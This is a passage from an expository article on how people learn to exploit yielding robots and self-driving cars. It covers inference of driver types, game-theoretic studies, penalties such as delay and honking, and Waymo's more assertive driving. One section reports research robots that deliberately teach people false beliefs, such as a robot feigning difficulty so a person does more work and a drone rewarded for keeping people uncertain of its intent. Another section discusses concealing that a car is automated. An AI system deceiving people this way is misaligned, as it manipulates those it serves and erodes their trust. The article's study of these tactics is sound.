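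| Driver | Starting probability | Chance of three accelerations | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, hasn't learned | 0.40 | 0.512 | 0.579 |
| Flexible, hasn't learned | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Hurried, has learned | 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.206 |
| Flexible, has learned | 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.206 |

The car's belief that she is hurried is now 0.78 instead of 0.985, and its belief that she has learned is 0.41. If every driver has learned, 0.78 is still too high, because the correct belief is 0.5. A fleet that recorded how many drivers accelerate could raise the starting probability of learning. If that probability were 0.9, three accelerations would bring the belief that she is hurried only to 0.52.

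With the penalties used earlier, the car should still retreat at a belief of 0.78. But learning the driver's type now appears to be worth 0.22 units of waiting, compared with 0.015 at the original belief, so the car has much more reason to look for a better test.

### What the extra hypothesis costs

The car now takes longer to recognise hurried drivers who haven't learned anything. If a driver accelerates at every nudge, the car's belief that they are hurried never rises above 0.78. The fourth acceleration lowers it slightly, because a driver who never makes room looks more like someone who has learned than like an ordinary hurried driver. For a hurried driver who accelerates at 80 per cent of nudges, the car typically needs about 60 encounters to reach a belief of 0.985, compared with about five under the original model.

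The car takes only slightly longer than before to recognise a flexible driver who hasn't learned to accelerate. After a driver makes room three times, the car's belief that she is flexible is 0.984, because people who have learned to accelerate rarely make room.

The nudge has also become a weaker test. The first one should provide 0.18 bits of information about the driver's type, down from 0.28. After three accelerations, another nudge should provide only 0.002 bits, while the slight drift within the car's own lane should provide 0.02, assuming drivers have learned nothing about the drift. A car with this model would therefore switch to the drift, which the original model rated as a poor probe.

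The robot would do so only if its engineers programmed it to value information about the driver's type. If it gave equal weight to information about whether she had learned, it would choose another nudge, which should provide 0.027 bits about the two questions combined. It would then keep testing whether she had learned, although it needs to find out whether she is willing to make room.

So far, the model has treated a driver as either having learned about the car before they meet or not. It is more realistic to let her learn during the encounter. Suppose she starts out knowing nothing about the car and has a 10 per cent chance of learning after each nudge. If she makes room three times and then accelerates three times, the original model returns to even odds that she is flexible, because it ignores the order of her reactions. The new model gives a probability of 0.92, or 0.47 if the same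 reactions come in the opposite order. This inference assumes that her type stays fixed.

### Learning what the robot can do

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that accounts for this kind of learning when it plans. In the experiment, a person and a robot arm clear a table together, earning a point for each object they put in a bin. The person doesn't know that the arm may knock a bin off the table, or that it can't lift the farther of two bottles while that bottle is full of water. Each time the robot tries an action, the person learns with probability α what that action leads to, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions.

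If the robot reaches for both bottles before the person knows about these limits, the arm stops and the pair scores 0. Once she moves the bin and empties the bottle, the same action scores 4. Reaching for only the nearer bottle scores 1 at first and 3 once she has learned to move the bin. If the robot does nothing, they score 2 from the cups she clears.

Nikolaidis and colleagues set α to 0.9 and gave each pair three rounds. The robot's best plan is then to reach for both bottles every time, knowing that it will probably fail in the first round. Its expected total is

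4α + 4 · [1 − (1 − α)²] ≈ 7.6

compared with 6.8 for reaching for only the nearer bottle and 6 for doing nothing. The first term is the expected score in round two, and the second is the expected score in round three, when the person has had two chances to learn.

Sixty people worked with either this robot or one that assumed a person who learned anything would learn everything. The second robot reached for the nearer bottle first because it assumed this would also teach the person about the farther one. Teams with the first robot scored 42 per cent more on average when the robots had to infer whether the person had learned, and 52 per cent more when an experimenter asked people what they would do next and told the robot. Both robots allowed for learning, so the gap came from what each assumed people would learn.

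The better robot's model was also inaccurate. It predicted that 90 per cent of people would respond correctly in round two, but 73 per cent did. Failing on purpose was still worthwhile at that rate, but with these payoffs the robot would do better to keep still if α fell below about 0.63.

The participants were real people who encountered the robot repeatedly, but only three times each. They also shared the robot's goal, so it had to infer only what they knew about the robot, not what they wanted.

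### Fitting the learning process to people

A single probability of learning is a crude description, because people often learn gradually and may ignore small surprises. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, fitted the learning process to data instead. They treat a person's understanding of the robot, written here as m, as something that changes with experience:

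m at the next moment = f(initial m, everything the person has seen and done)

Nobody can measure m directly, so the researchers search for the function f and the initial m that make the person's recorded actions most likely. They assume that she is noisily rational, given what she understands at each moment. They represent f with a neural network so that they don't have to decide in advance whether people learn by Bayes' rule or in some other way.

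Tian and colleagues first tested this on simulated people so they could compare the fitted rule with the true one. Some learners adjusted their understanding a little after every observation, and others adjusted it only after a large enough surprise. With 50 recordings from each setting, a robot that taught people using the fitted rule did about as well as one with the true rule.

They then recorded 12 people as they learned to steer a real robot arm with hand gestures, and tested the result on 10 others. The arm had a bias that pulled it to one side. The teaching robot exaggerated this bias at first, which showed people more clearly what to correct. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones than when they practised without teaching. Each person gave three demonstrations of about a minute with each version, so the study covers learning within minutes.

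Tian and colleagues assume that people don't take the robot's choices into account when they act. That assumption suits someone learning how a robot arm moves, but not a driver who learns that a car retreats, because she accelerates precisely because she expects it to retreat. In principle, m could stand for her estimate of how often the car retreats, but fitting f would require recordings of drivers from their first encounters onwards.

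### Predicting habits without explaining them

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, describe a robot that predicts a person's next strategy without trying to represent what she understands. The robot meets her repeatedly and records only its own movements and rewards. One neural network compresses each encounter into a few numbers that stand for her strategy, such as where she hid in a game of tag. Another uses her last several strategies to summarise how she tends to change them. A third uses both summaries to predict her next strategy. The robot trains these networks by checking whether the predictions would let it reconstruct the rewards it received.

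Twenty-two people played tag against this program and against an earlier one that assumes everyone reacts the same way. Each program started with no experience and played 15,000 rounds, or nearly 700 per person. The new program caught people 37 per cent more often. By the end, it also led them to hide more often in the half of the playing area that it could reach quickly.

This is unusually long exposure for a study with real people, and they had every reason to outwit the program. But the program needed thousands of rounds to perform well, far more than a car could have with one driver. In a second experiment, Parekh and Losey trained a robot arm on 10,000 encounters with simulated people, then had 11 real people choose blocks alongside it for 30 rounds with each method. The arm had to predict each person's choice, and the new method did this better than the earlier one for 10 of the 11.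 However, the researchers had asked people to keep to a consistent pattern, which makes them easier to predict than someone who is still changing.

The one exception chose blocks in a pattern that hadn't appeared in training. In a simulated game of tag, performance also dropped when partners used unfamiliar rules to evade capture, then recovered over 1,000 rounds.

Even with perfect predictions, the nudging car could not infer what a driver wants. When hurried and flexible drivers respond to nudges in the same way, the networks will produce the same summary for both. The car could use that summary to predict whether a driver will accelerate at the next nudge, but not to infer whether the driver would mind letting it in.

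### Drivers who stop yielding

Parekh and Losey's robot treats changes in a person's habits as random. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) model the robot's own behaviour as a cause of those changes. They first measured what happens when a car with a fixed model of drivers keeps trying to slow them down.

Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress without crashing, while the car was rewarded for slowing them down. Online, people chose to pass the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. In the simulator, drivers got further by the end in all three settings.

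This is direct evidence that people adapt to a car that uses its movements to change theirs. The simulator drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so improvement in their general driving skill probably explains little of the change. But the study had no comparison group that encountered a car not designed to influence them. The car also didn't infer anyone's intent, so the results don't show how much the drivers' adaptation would have misled its inferences.

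Sagheb and colleagues' remedy has two layers of hidden state. The driver's current strategy is z, such as driving defensively, and φ is the rule by which she changes it:

her action = π(situation, z)

next z = g(situation, both cars' actions, z, φ)

next φ = h(situation, both cars' actions, φ)

A driver may start with the rule "slow down when the car merges" and, after many merges, switch to "speed up when it merges". Earlier methods treat this rule, φ, as constant or leave it out. In the new method, the car keeps a belief about both z and φ, and plans for how its current actions will affect her rule later. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so the researchers approximate it.

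The first test used simulated drivers. One kind of driver began to insist on going first if the car had merged ahead of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and became cautious again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the car that planned for such changes slowed the drivers more and had fewer collisions than the car with the fixed model. The planning car's model included both of the roles the simulated driver could adopt, an advantage it would lack on a road.

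Twenty real people then drove in a simulator, meeting each of three cars 60 times. One car used the two-layer model, one used the fixed model, and one used the fixed model with random noise added to its movements. The two-layer car was the best at slowing drivers on the highway and at crossing ahead of them at the intersection. It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Drivers found it the hardest to predict, so some of its success may have come from being hard to learn about rather than from an accurate model of how people learn.

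### A car that both signals and probes

Human drivers also try to learn about each other and make their own intentions clear. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a driving model that combines the two. A driver who wants to change lanes chooses a path partly to show how much she needs the gap and partly to find out how much space the driver in the next lane wants to keep. The model rewards each path for the information it is expected to convey and obtain, as well as for speed, comfort and safety. In the model, she reasons one level deeper than the driver she is trying to influence.

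Li and colleagues fitted the rewards to recordings of real highway traffic. Including communication in the model cut its prediction error by up to 20 per cent for lane changes that drivers had to make. Seeking and receiving information contributed more than expressing intent, and drivers differed most in how much they sought information. Questionnaire scores from people in a driving simulator correlated with the model's measures of communication.

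The model covers beliefs that shift during a single lane change, with each driver's preferences fixed at the start, so it doesn't address what a commuter learns about a car over several weeks. It could still help a car recognise that a driver who brakes or accelerates may be trying to communicate with it.

Li and colleagues build on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory of how a sender can influence a receiver's beliefs by committing in advance to a way of choosing signals. If the receiver knows how the sender chooses signals, her beliefs after receiving them must average out to her starting belief. Some signals can therefore make her more confident only if others make her less confident.

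Engineers could use the same property to check the nudging car. If half of all drivers are hurried and the response model is right, the car's belief in "hurried" should still average 0.5 across many drivers after it has nudged them. But if every driver has learned to accelerate in response to 90 per cent of nudges, the original car's average belief after three nudges is 0.92.

### When the person allows for the robot's model

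A driver can also learn that the car now accounts for the possibility that drivers learn. Suppose the car stops retreating once it infers that she has probably learned its habits. With the starting probability of 0.2, it would reach that point after six accelerations in a row. After ten, it would put the probability that she has learned at 0.62.

She can avoid this by occasionally making room. If she makes room at two of ten nudges and accelerates at the other eight, the car's belief that she has learned is 0.24 and its belief that she is hurried is 0.88, so she passes as a hurried driver who has learned nothing. The car can't solve this by adding a hypothesis for drivers who do this deliberately, because they would react to the nudge exactly as ordinary hurried drivers do.

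She doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. If the car sometimes holds its position after a long run of accelerations, she may discover by trial and error that letting it in now and then works better. None of the experiments with real people in this section tested whether a robot that accounts for people's learning is better at inferring what they want, or whether people find a way around it once they get used to it.

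### Using the model to mislead people

A robot that can predict what people will learn from its actions can also choose actions that teach them something false. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) describe a person and a robot carrying plates to a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but only one of them can carry at a time. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying u plates in a round, the robot loses 0.2u² points and the person loses 0.25u². The person doesn't know how many points the robot loses for carrying plates.

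If she did know it, the robot would bring two plates each time and she would bring none, which would give the robot 2.4 points and her 4. Instead, the robot brings one plate in the first round. She assumes it isn't trying to influence her, infers that carrying plates is hard for it, and brings two herself in the second round. The robot gets 2.8 points and she gets 2.

Suspicion protects her only if she already has some idea of how hard carrying is for the robot. If she starts out fairly confident that it's easy and realises that the robot may be misleading her, one plate isn't enough to change her mind, and the robot has to carry everything. But if she thinks every difficulty from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, she ends up carrying two plates even though she knows the robot may be misleading her.

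Misleading someone doesn't always leave them worse off. In another simulation, a person and a robot pushed a table towards a goal. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, to convince her that it gave little weight to reaching the goal. She took over sooner, and the combined error and effort fell for both of them. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the tactic could leave the robot with more combined error and effort than simpler strategies would have.

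Ten real people then balanced a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot, in five trials with each of two strategies. Under one strategy, the robot always helped. Under the other, it unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get people more involved, which could be useful in rehabilitation. People did become more active, although the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, they agreed less that this second robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright (3.45 against 5.60), even though that was still its goal. They misjudged the goal without noticing that anything was unclear, since they felt they understood the robot about equally well under both strategies.

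Tian and colleagues also simulated a robot that changed what a person wanted by guiding a shared arm towards a different tray until the person preferred it. This helped because the robot knew the other trays were too full. If the robot had been wrong about which tray was best, it would have changed the person's mind just as readily.

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, say openly that robots may mislead people to keep their influence. They gave a drone an extra reward for keeping people unsure whether it wanted to avoid a collision:

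total reward = task reward + λ · H(the person's next belief)

Unlike a probing car, which acts to learn about the person, this drone acts to make the person less certain about it. It switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Eleven people crossed its path 25 times when it behaved this way and 25 times when it was predictable, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them. On a road, the same tactic would leave drivers unsure whether an approaching car intended to avoid hitting them.

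## Making it pay less to exploit the robot

Besides changing how the robot interprets people or plans around them, engineers can reduce what people gain by exploiting it. At the four-way stop, going first is worthwhile for the other driver only when the chance that the car yields is above c/(b + c). The car could therefore yield less often, make its yielding depend on how the other driver behaves, or impose a small penalty on anyone who cuts it off.

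Once exploiting the car stops being worthwhile for some drivers, different types may again respond differently. Suppose the car nudges towards the next lane, where a driver can accelerate to keep her place. Keeping it is worth 4 to a hurried driver and 1 to a flexible one, and either loses 4 if she accelerates and the car doesn't retreat. A hurried driver should accelerate if the chance that the car retreats is above 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and a flexible driver only if it is above 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8.

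If the car retreats 90 per cent of the time, hurried and unhurried drivers both accelerate, so the car can't tell them apart by nudging. If it retreats 65 per cent of the time, only hurried drivers accelerate, so the car can distinguish the two types with one nudge. If it retreats only 40 per cent of the time, neither type accelerates and the nudge is useless again. Real drivers are less exact, so the three policies would differ less in practice.

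Under the middle policy, the car has to hold its position 35 per cent of the time against drivers it has correctly identified as hurried, to discourage flexible drivers from exploiting it. With the penalties used earlier, 1 for retreating and 20 for holding against a hurried driver, it loses 3.8 per encounter on average. A car that always retreats loses only 1, so on these figures always retreating is better, even though it lets flexible drivers exploit the car.

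### The game of chicken

Karpus and colleagues had people play Chicken with AI agents. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A player gains by going only if the other yields, so the game can settle into a pattern where one player always goes and the other always yields.

The game also has a balanced solution in which both players are unpredictable. With the payoffs of the four-way stop, each yields with probability c/(b + c), which makes going and yielding equally good for the other. If b is 1 and c is 19, each yields 95 per cent of the time, and both go in one encounter out of 400.

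Millard-Ball (2018) applied the game to crosswalks in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. Pedestrians today usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. The risk of driver error therefore deters pedestrians, although nobody intends it to. An automated car that is never drunk or distracted removes this deterrent, so pedestrians can cross in front of it with impunity as long as it has room to brake.

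In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of the argument, Millard-Ball adds that a good way to win at Chicken is to prefer death to losing, which a risk-averse car can't do. Automated cars might even cut in front of each other, since each could count on the other to brake.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considers. Pedestrians might take over city centres, or governments might keep them off the road with fences and fines. In the third, people keep driving themselves because human drivers get through town faster. If automated cars are safer, pedestrians who exploit them could cause more deaths by discouraging people from using them.

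### Why a car that must never collide can't threaten to

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) turns the game of Chicken into a series of quick decisions called *sequential chicken*. A vehicle and a pedestrian each move along a row of squares towards the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but if they reach the crossing point together, both receive a much larger penalty.

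Let v(y, x) be the payoffs they can expect when the vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away. Then

v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y − 1, x − 1), v(y − 1, x − 2), v(y − 2, x − 1) and v(y − 2, x − 2)

Each of the four combinations of speeds has its own outcome. The value is what each player can expect when neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. Working outwards from the crossing point gives the best strategy at every distance.

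If the two are evenly matched, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will. Once only one of them slows down, the other goes first. Fox and colleagues show that when position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies for both sides must include some chance of a collision.

Now suppose the vehicle must always slow down when a collision would otherwise happen. On the last turn, the pedestrian can safely go fast because she knows the vehicle will slow. On the turn before, she knows how the last one will end, so she has no reason to slow then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The vehicle could accelerate towards her and brake late, but this bluff works only until she learns that it always brakes. On a street with enough pedestrians, the vehicle never gets through. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot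 problem*.

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical. They add that if engineers programmed a car to hit people occasionally, the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated.

### Penalties short of a crash

A milder penalty also works if the vehicle imposes it more often. Suppose the nudging car always retreats, but any driver who accelerates against it always loses 2, for example through a short delay. Keeping their place is worth 4 to a hurried driver and 1 to a flexible one, so only hurried drivers accelerate. The car learns each driver's type and loses 0.5 per encounter on average, plus whatever it loses by imposing the delay. This total is much smaller than its loss from holding its position at random.

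Camara and Fox discuss penalties such as sounding the horn, spraying water, showing offenders on a video billboard and coming uncomfortably close. They note that engineers have almost no precedent for deliberately making the public worse off, even slightly, and that the legal position is unclear.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested delay as a penalty. A *Stackelberg punishment* is the policy that gives the car the highest payoff while keeping the other driver's payoff below a chosen limit, assuming the driver responds in the way that is best for her. Participants in an online game drove over a one-lane bridge 20 times, with a virtual self-driving car approaching from the other side. Whoever started closer had priority. Participants earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

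One version of the car always backed off the bridge if the participant forced her way on. The other also backed off, but in the next round it crept across the bridge, honking, until she could earn no more than 2 cents. If she then respected its priority, it went back to cooperating.

About 85 per cent of participants forced the car back at least once. All 16 who faced the always-cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the punishing car. This is good evidence that people exploit a submissive car when they are paid for speed, and that a penalty stops some of them. The results don't separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn, although participants mostly cited the delay in their comments.

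The penalty depended on a driver's actions, not on an estimate of her type, so she couldn't avoid it by pretending to be in a hurry. The median rule for choosing a walking speed similarly removes the reward for exaggerating.

Participants met the same car every round, which rarely happens on a road. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used to calculate the policy, crossing first was worth about 12 cents and waiting about 10. Forcing the car back therefore gained a driver 2 cents and cost her at least 8 in the next round. A loss of 8 cents outweighs that gain only if the next car has more than a 25% chance of recognising her. A fleet would probably have to identify drivers and share records to reach that figure, and Camara and Fox point out that European privacy law restricts the use of data on individuals.

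A car can make pedestrians uncomfortable immediately, without identifying them. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of sequential chicken with a real automated vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to move slowly too. It sometimes slowed for them and sometimes kept going, and a person on board could cut the power.

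Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. In the best fit, the penalty c for meeting at the crossing point was equivalent to only 3 seconds of lost time. People surely care more than that about being hit, so the figure may reflect the discomfort of a near miss or confidence that the operator would intervene. The operator made three emergency stops, all for people who said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The safeguard had lowered c for them, as a car's emergency braking does for drivers.

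The vehicle went first in 43 per cent of the conflicts, but this doesn't measure how well firmness works. The experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, and nobody faced a vehicle that always yielded.

### A car that responds to the other driver

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared a responsive car with two that followed a fixed policy. Fifty New York drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets each met an automated car 12 times at junctions without traffic lights. The responsive car decided when to cross using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The never-yield car drove straight through, while the always-yield car braked and then crept towards the junction at a steady speed.

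Yang and colleagues analysed drivers' questionnaire answers about the 544 of 600 encounters in which the driver noticed the other car. On five-point scales, drivers found the responsive car 0.49 points less stressful than the always-yield car and 0.78 points less stressful than the never-yield car. They felt more relaxed with it by 0.55 and 0.90 points, respectively. They were 0.39 points less hesitant with it than with the always-yield car, but about as hesitant as with the never-yield car.

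Clear movement therefore seems to reduce hesitation whether or not the car gives way. Several drivers said they couldn't tell what the creeping car intended, and one called it pushy. The car that never yielded was easier to read, but 20 drivers called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless.

The study doesn't show whether a responsive car is harder to exploit. Drivers weren't rewarded for going first, and the three cars looked identical and appeared in random order, so people had little chance to learn which one would yield. The simulator recorded how they drove, but the paper leaves the analysis of that data for later. A responsive car could even be easy to exploit if its network has learned to give way to anyone who pushes forward.

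Making the car's response depend on priority would avoid that problem. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 British drivers videos of conflicts at junctions without signals and in weaving traffic. The drivers wanted automated cars to drive assertively when they had priority and hold back when they didn't. When priority was unclear, the drivers generally preferred caution, though they accepted assertive driving where cars crossed paths at low speed. The drivers were only judging videos, but their answers suggest that people would accept a car that no longer yielded when it had priority.

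### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that the company was testing more humanlike driving. David Margines, a director of product management, said that an assertive driver is more predictable and that the change had made the cars safer. SFist had not seen the data behind this. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*, Margines had expected a trade-off between obeying the law and delivering passengers on time, but found none.

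*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that by December another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, was describing the aim as "confidently assertive" driving. He said the company needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Both men's reasons concern predictability and traffic flow, but a car that waits less often also gives people fewer chances to exploit it.

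Bindley also describes apparent traffic violations. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, another changed lanes without signalling, and a resident repeated a friend's account of one rolling through a stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that the more aggressive driving undermines the safety record that was the cars' main selling point.

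Good Morning America reported that school officials in Austin had counted at least 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses, which Waymo blamed on a software issue. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the child had minor injuries. The Verge (2026) quotes safety experts who found such incidents worrying given the company's aim. None of these reports shows that assertive programming caused the incidents.

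Crash figures from 2026 favour Waymo but don't settle whether assertiveness helps. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The difference was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The Institute's study covers about 50 million driverless miles, and Waymo had driven 100 million by December 2025, so much of the data probably predates the switch to more assertive driving.

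None of this measures whether people now push in front of Waymos less often. Researchers could find out by comparing cut-ins recorded before and after the change, preferably in the same places and at similar speeds.

Any effect may take time to appear. Using the rule given earlier, a driver who has seen a car yield 100 times out of 100 would estimate the chance that it yields at about 0.99. If new software makes the car yield only 85 per cent of the time, her estimate would typically take about 41 more encounters to fall below 0.95. Until then she would keep going first, and about six of those attempts would end in a conflict. Warning drivers of the change in advance could reduce the number of conflicts.

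### Hiding that a car is automated

A company could instead make its automated cars look like other cars. Millard-Ball's argument depends on pedestrians being able to recognise automated cars, and The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people who can't may wait until they're sure they've been seen.

Suppose human drivers yield 80 per cent of the time, automated cars always yield, and a driver can't tell them apart. If her threshold for going first is a 0.95 probability that the other car yields, she gains by going first only if automated cars make up more than three-quarters of the traffic. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) similarly models a cyclist's encounter at a junction as a game in which chance decides whether the vehicle is automated or human-driven.

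Hiding that a probing car is automated would also help it, because a model of people's responses fitted to ordinary traffic would stay accurate for longer. It would prevent people from changing their behavior based on appearance alone, as Dutch drivers did when they accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that merely looked automated. But the car's movements could still give it away, and an empty driver's seat is hard to hide. People can also learn that a car backs off without knowing what is driving it.

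The strongest reason against concealing that a car is automated is that people look to drivers for information. One of Yang and colleagues' participants described meeting Waymos at San Francisco junctions, where both cars stopped for up to 30 seconds because gestures and eye contact didn't work. Someone who doesn't know that a car is automated may wait for a nod that never comes, or assume that a person in the front seat has seen them.

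### Who pays for a firmer car

A firmer car can endanger people who never tried to exploit it. A child or a confused pedestrian may not notice the threat, so the car must be able to stop for them whatever its policy towards everyone else. People may then learn that it always stops in the end. The milder penalties therefore matter because they let a car stop for someone and still make pushing in front of it not worthwhile.

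A firm robot can also fail to yield to people who have the right of way. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymos often didn't stop for *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler when he took one step into a crosswalk and paused. Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

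A car that yields to people who keep walking and passes those who hesitate rewards boldness. Pedestrians who learn this will keep walking whether or not they are in a hurry, so the car can infer less from their movement about what they want. Yielding to whoever has the right of way avoids this and leaves people free to use that right. A pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk because she trusts the car to stop isn't necessarily exploiting it. Millard-Ball suggests that planners could welcome this new confidence and build streets around people on foot.

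Participants in the bridge experiment seem to have accepted a penalty tied to priority. Of those who faced the punishing car, 85 per cent called its driving fair, nearly as many as the 91 per cent who said the same of the always-cautious car. Only 32 per cent of people who faced the cautious car thought their own driving had been fair, compared with 73 per cent of those who faced the punishing one.

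The remedies also differ in how honest they are. Concealment depends on people not knowing what they are dealing with, and a late-braking bluff depends on their believing something false. A penalty works better when people understand it. Cooper and colleagues found informally that participants didn't see why the car was blocking them until it honked. Soni and Fox told pedestrians truthfully that the vehicle might try to pass in front of them, because they thought accurate expectations would help both sides. If the rule is published, people also learn exactly how far they can push the car, so the penalty has to be worth avoiding even for someone who knows the car will never hit them.
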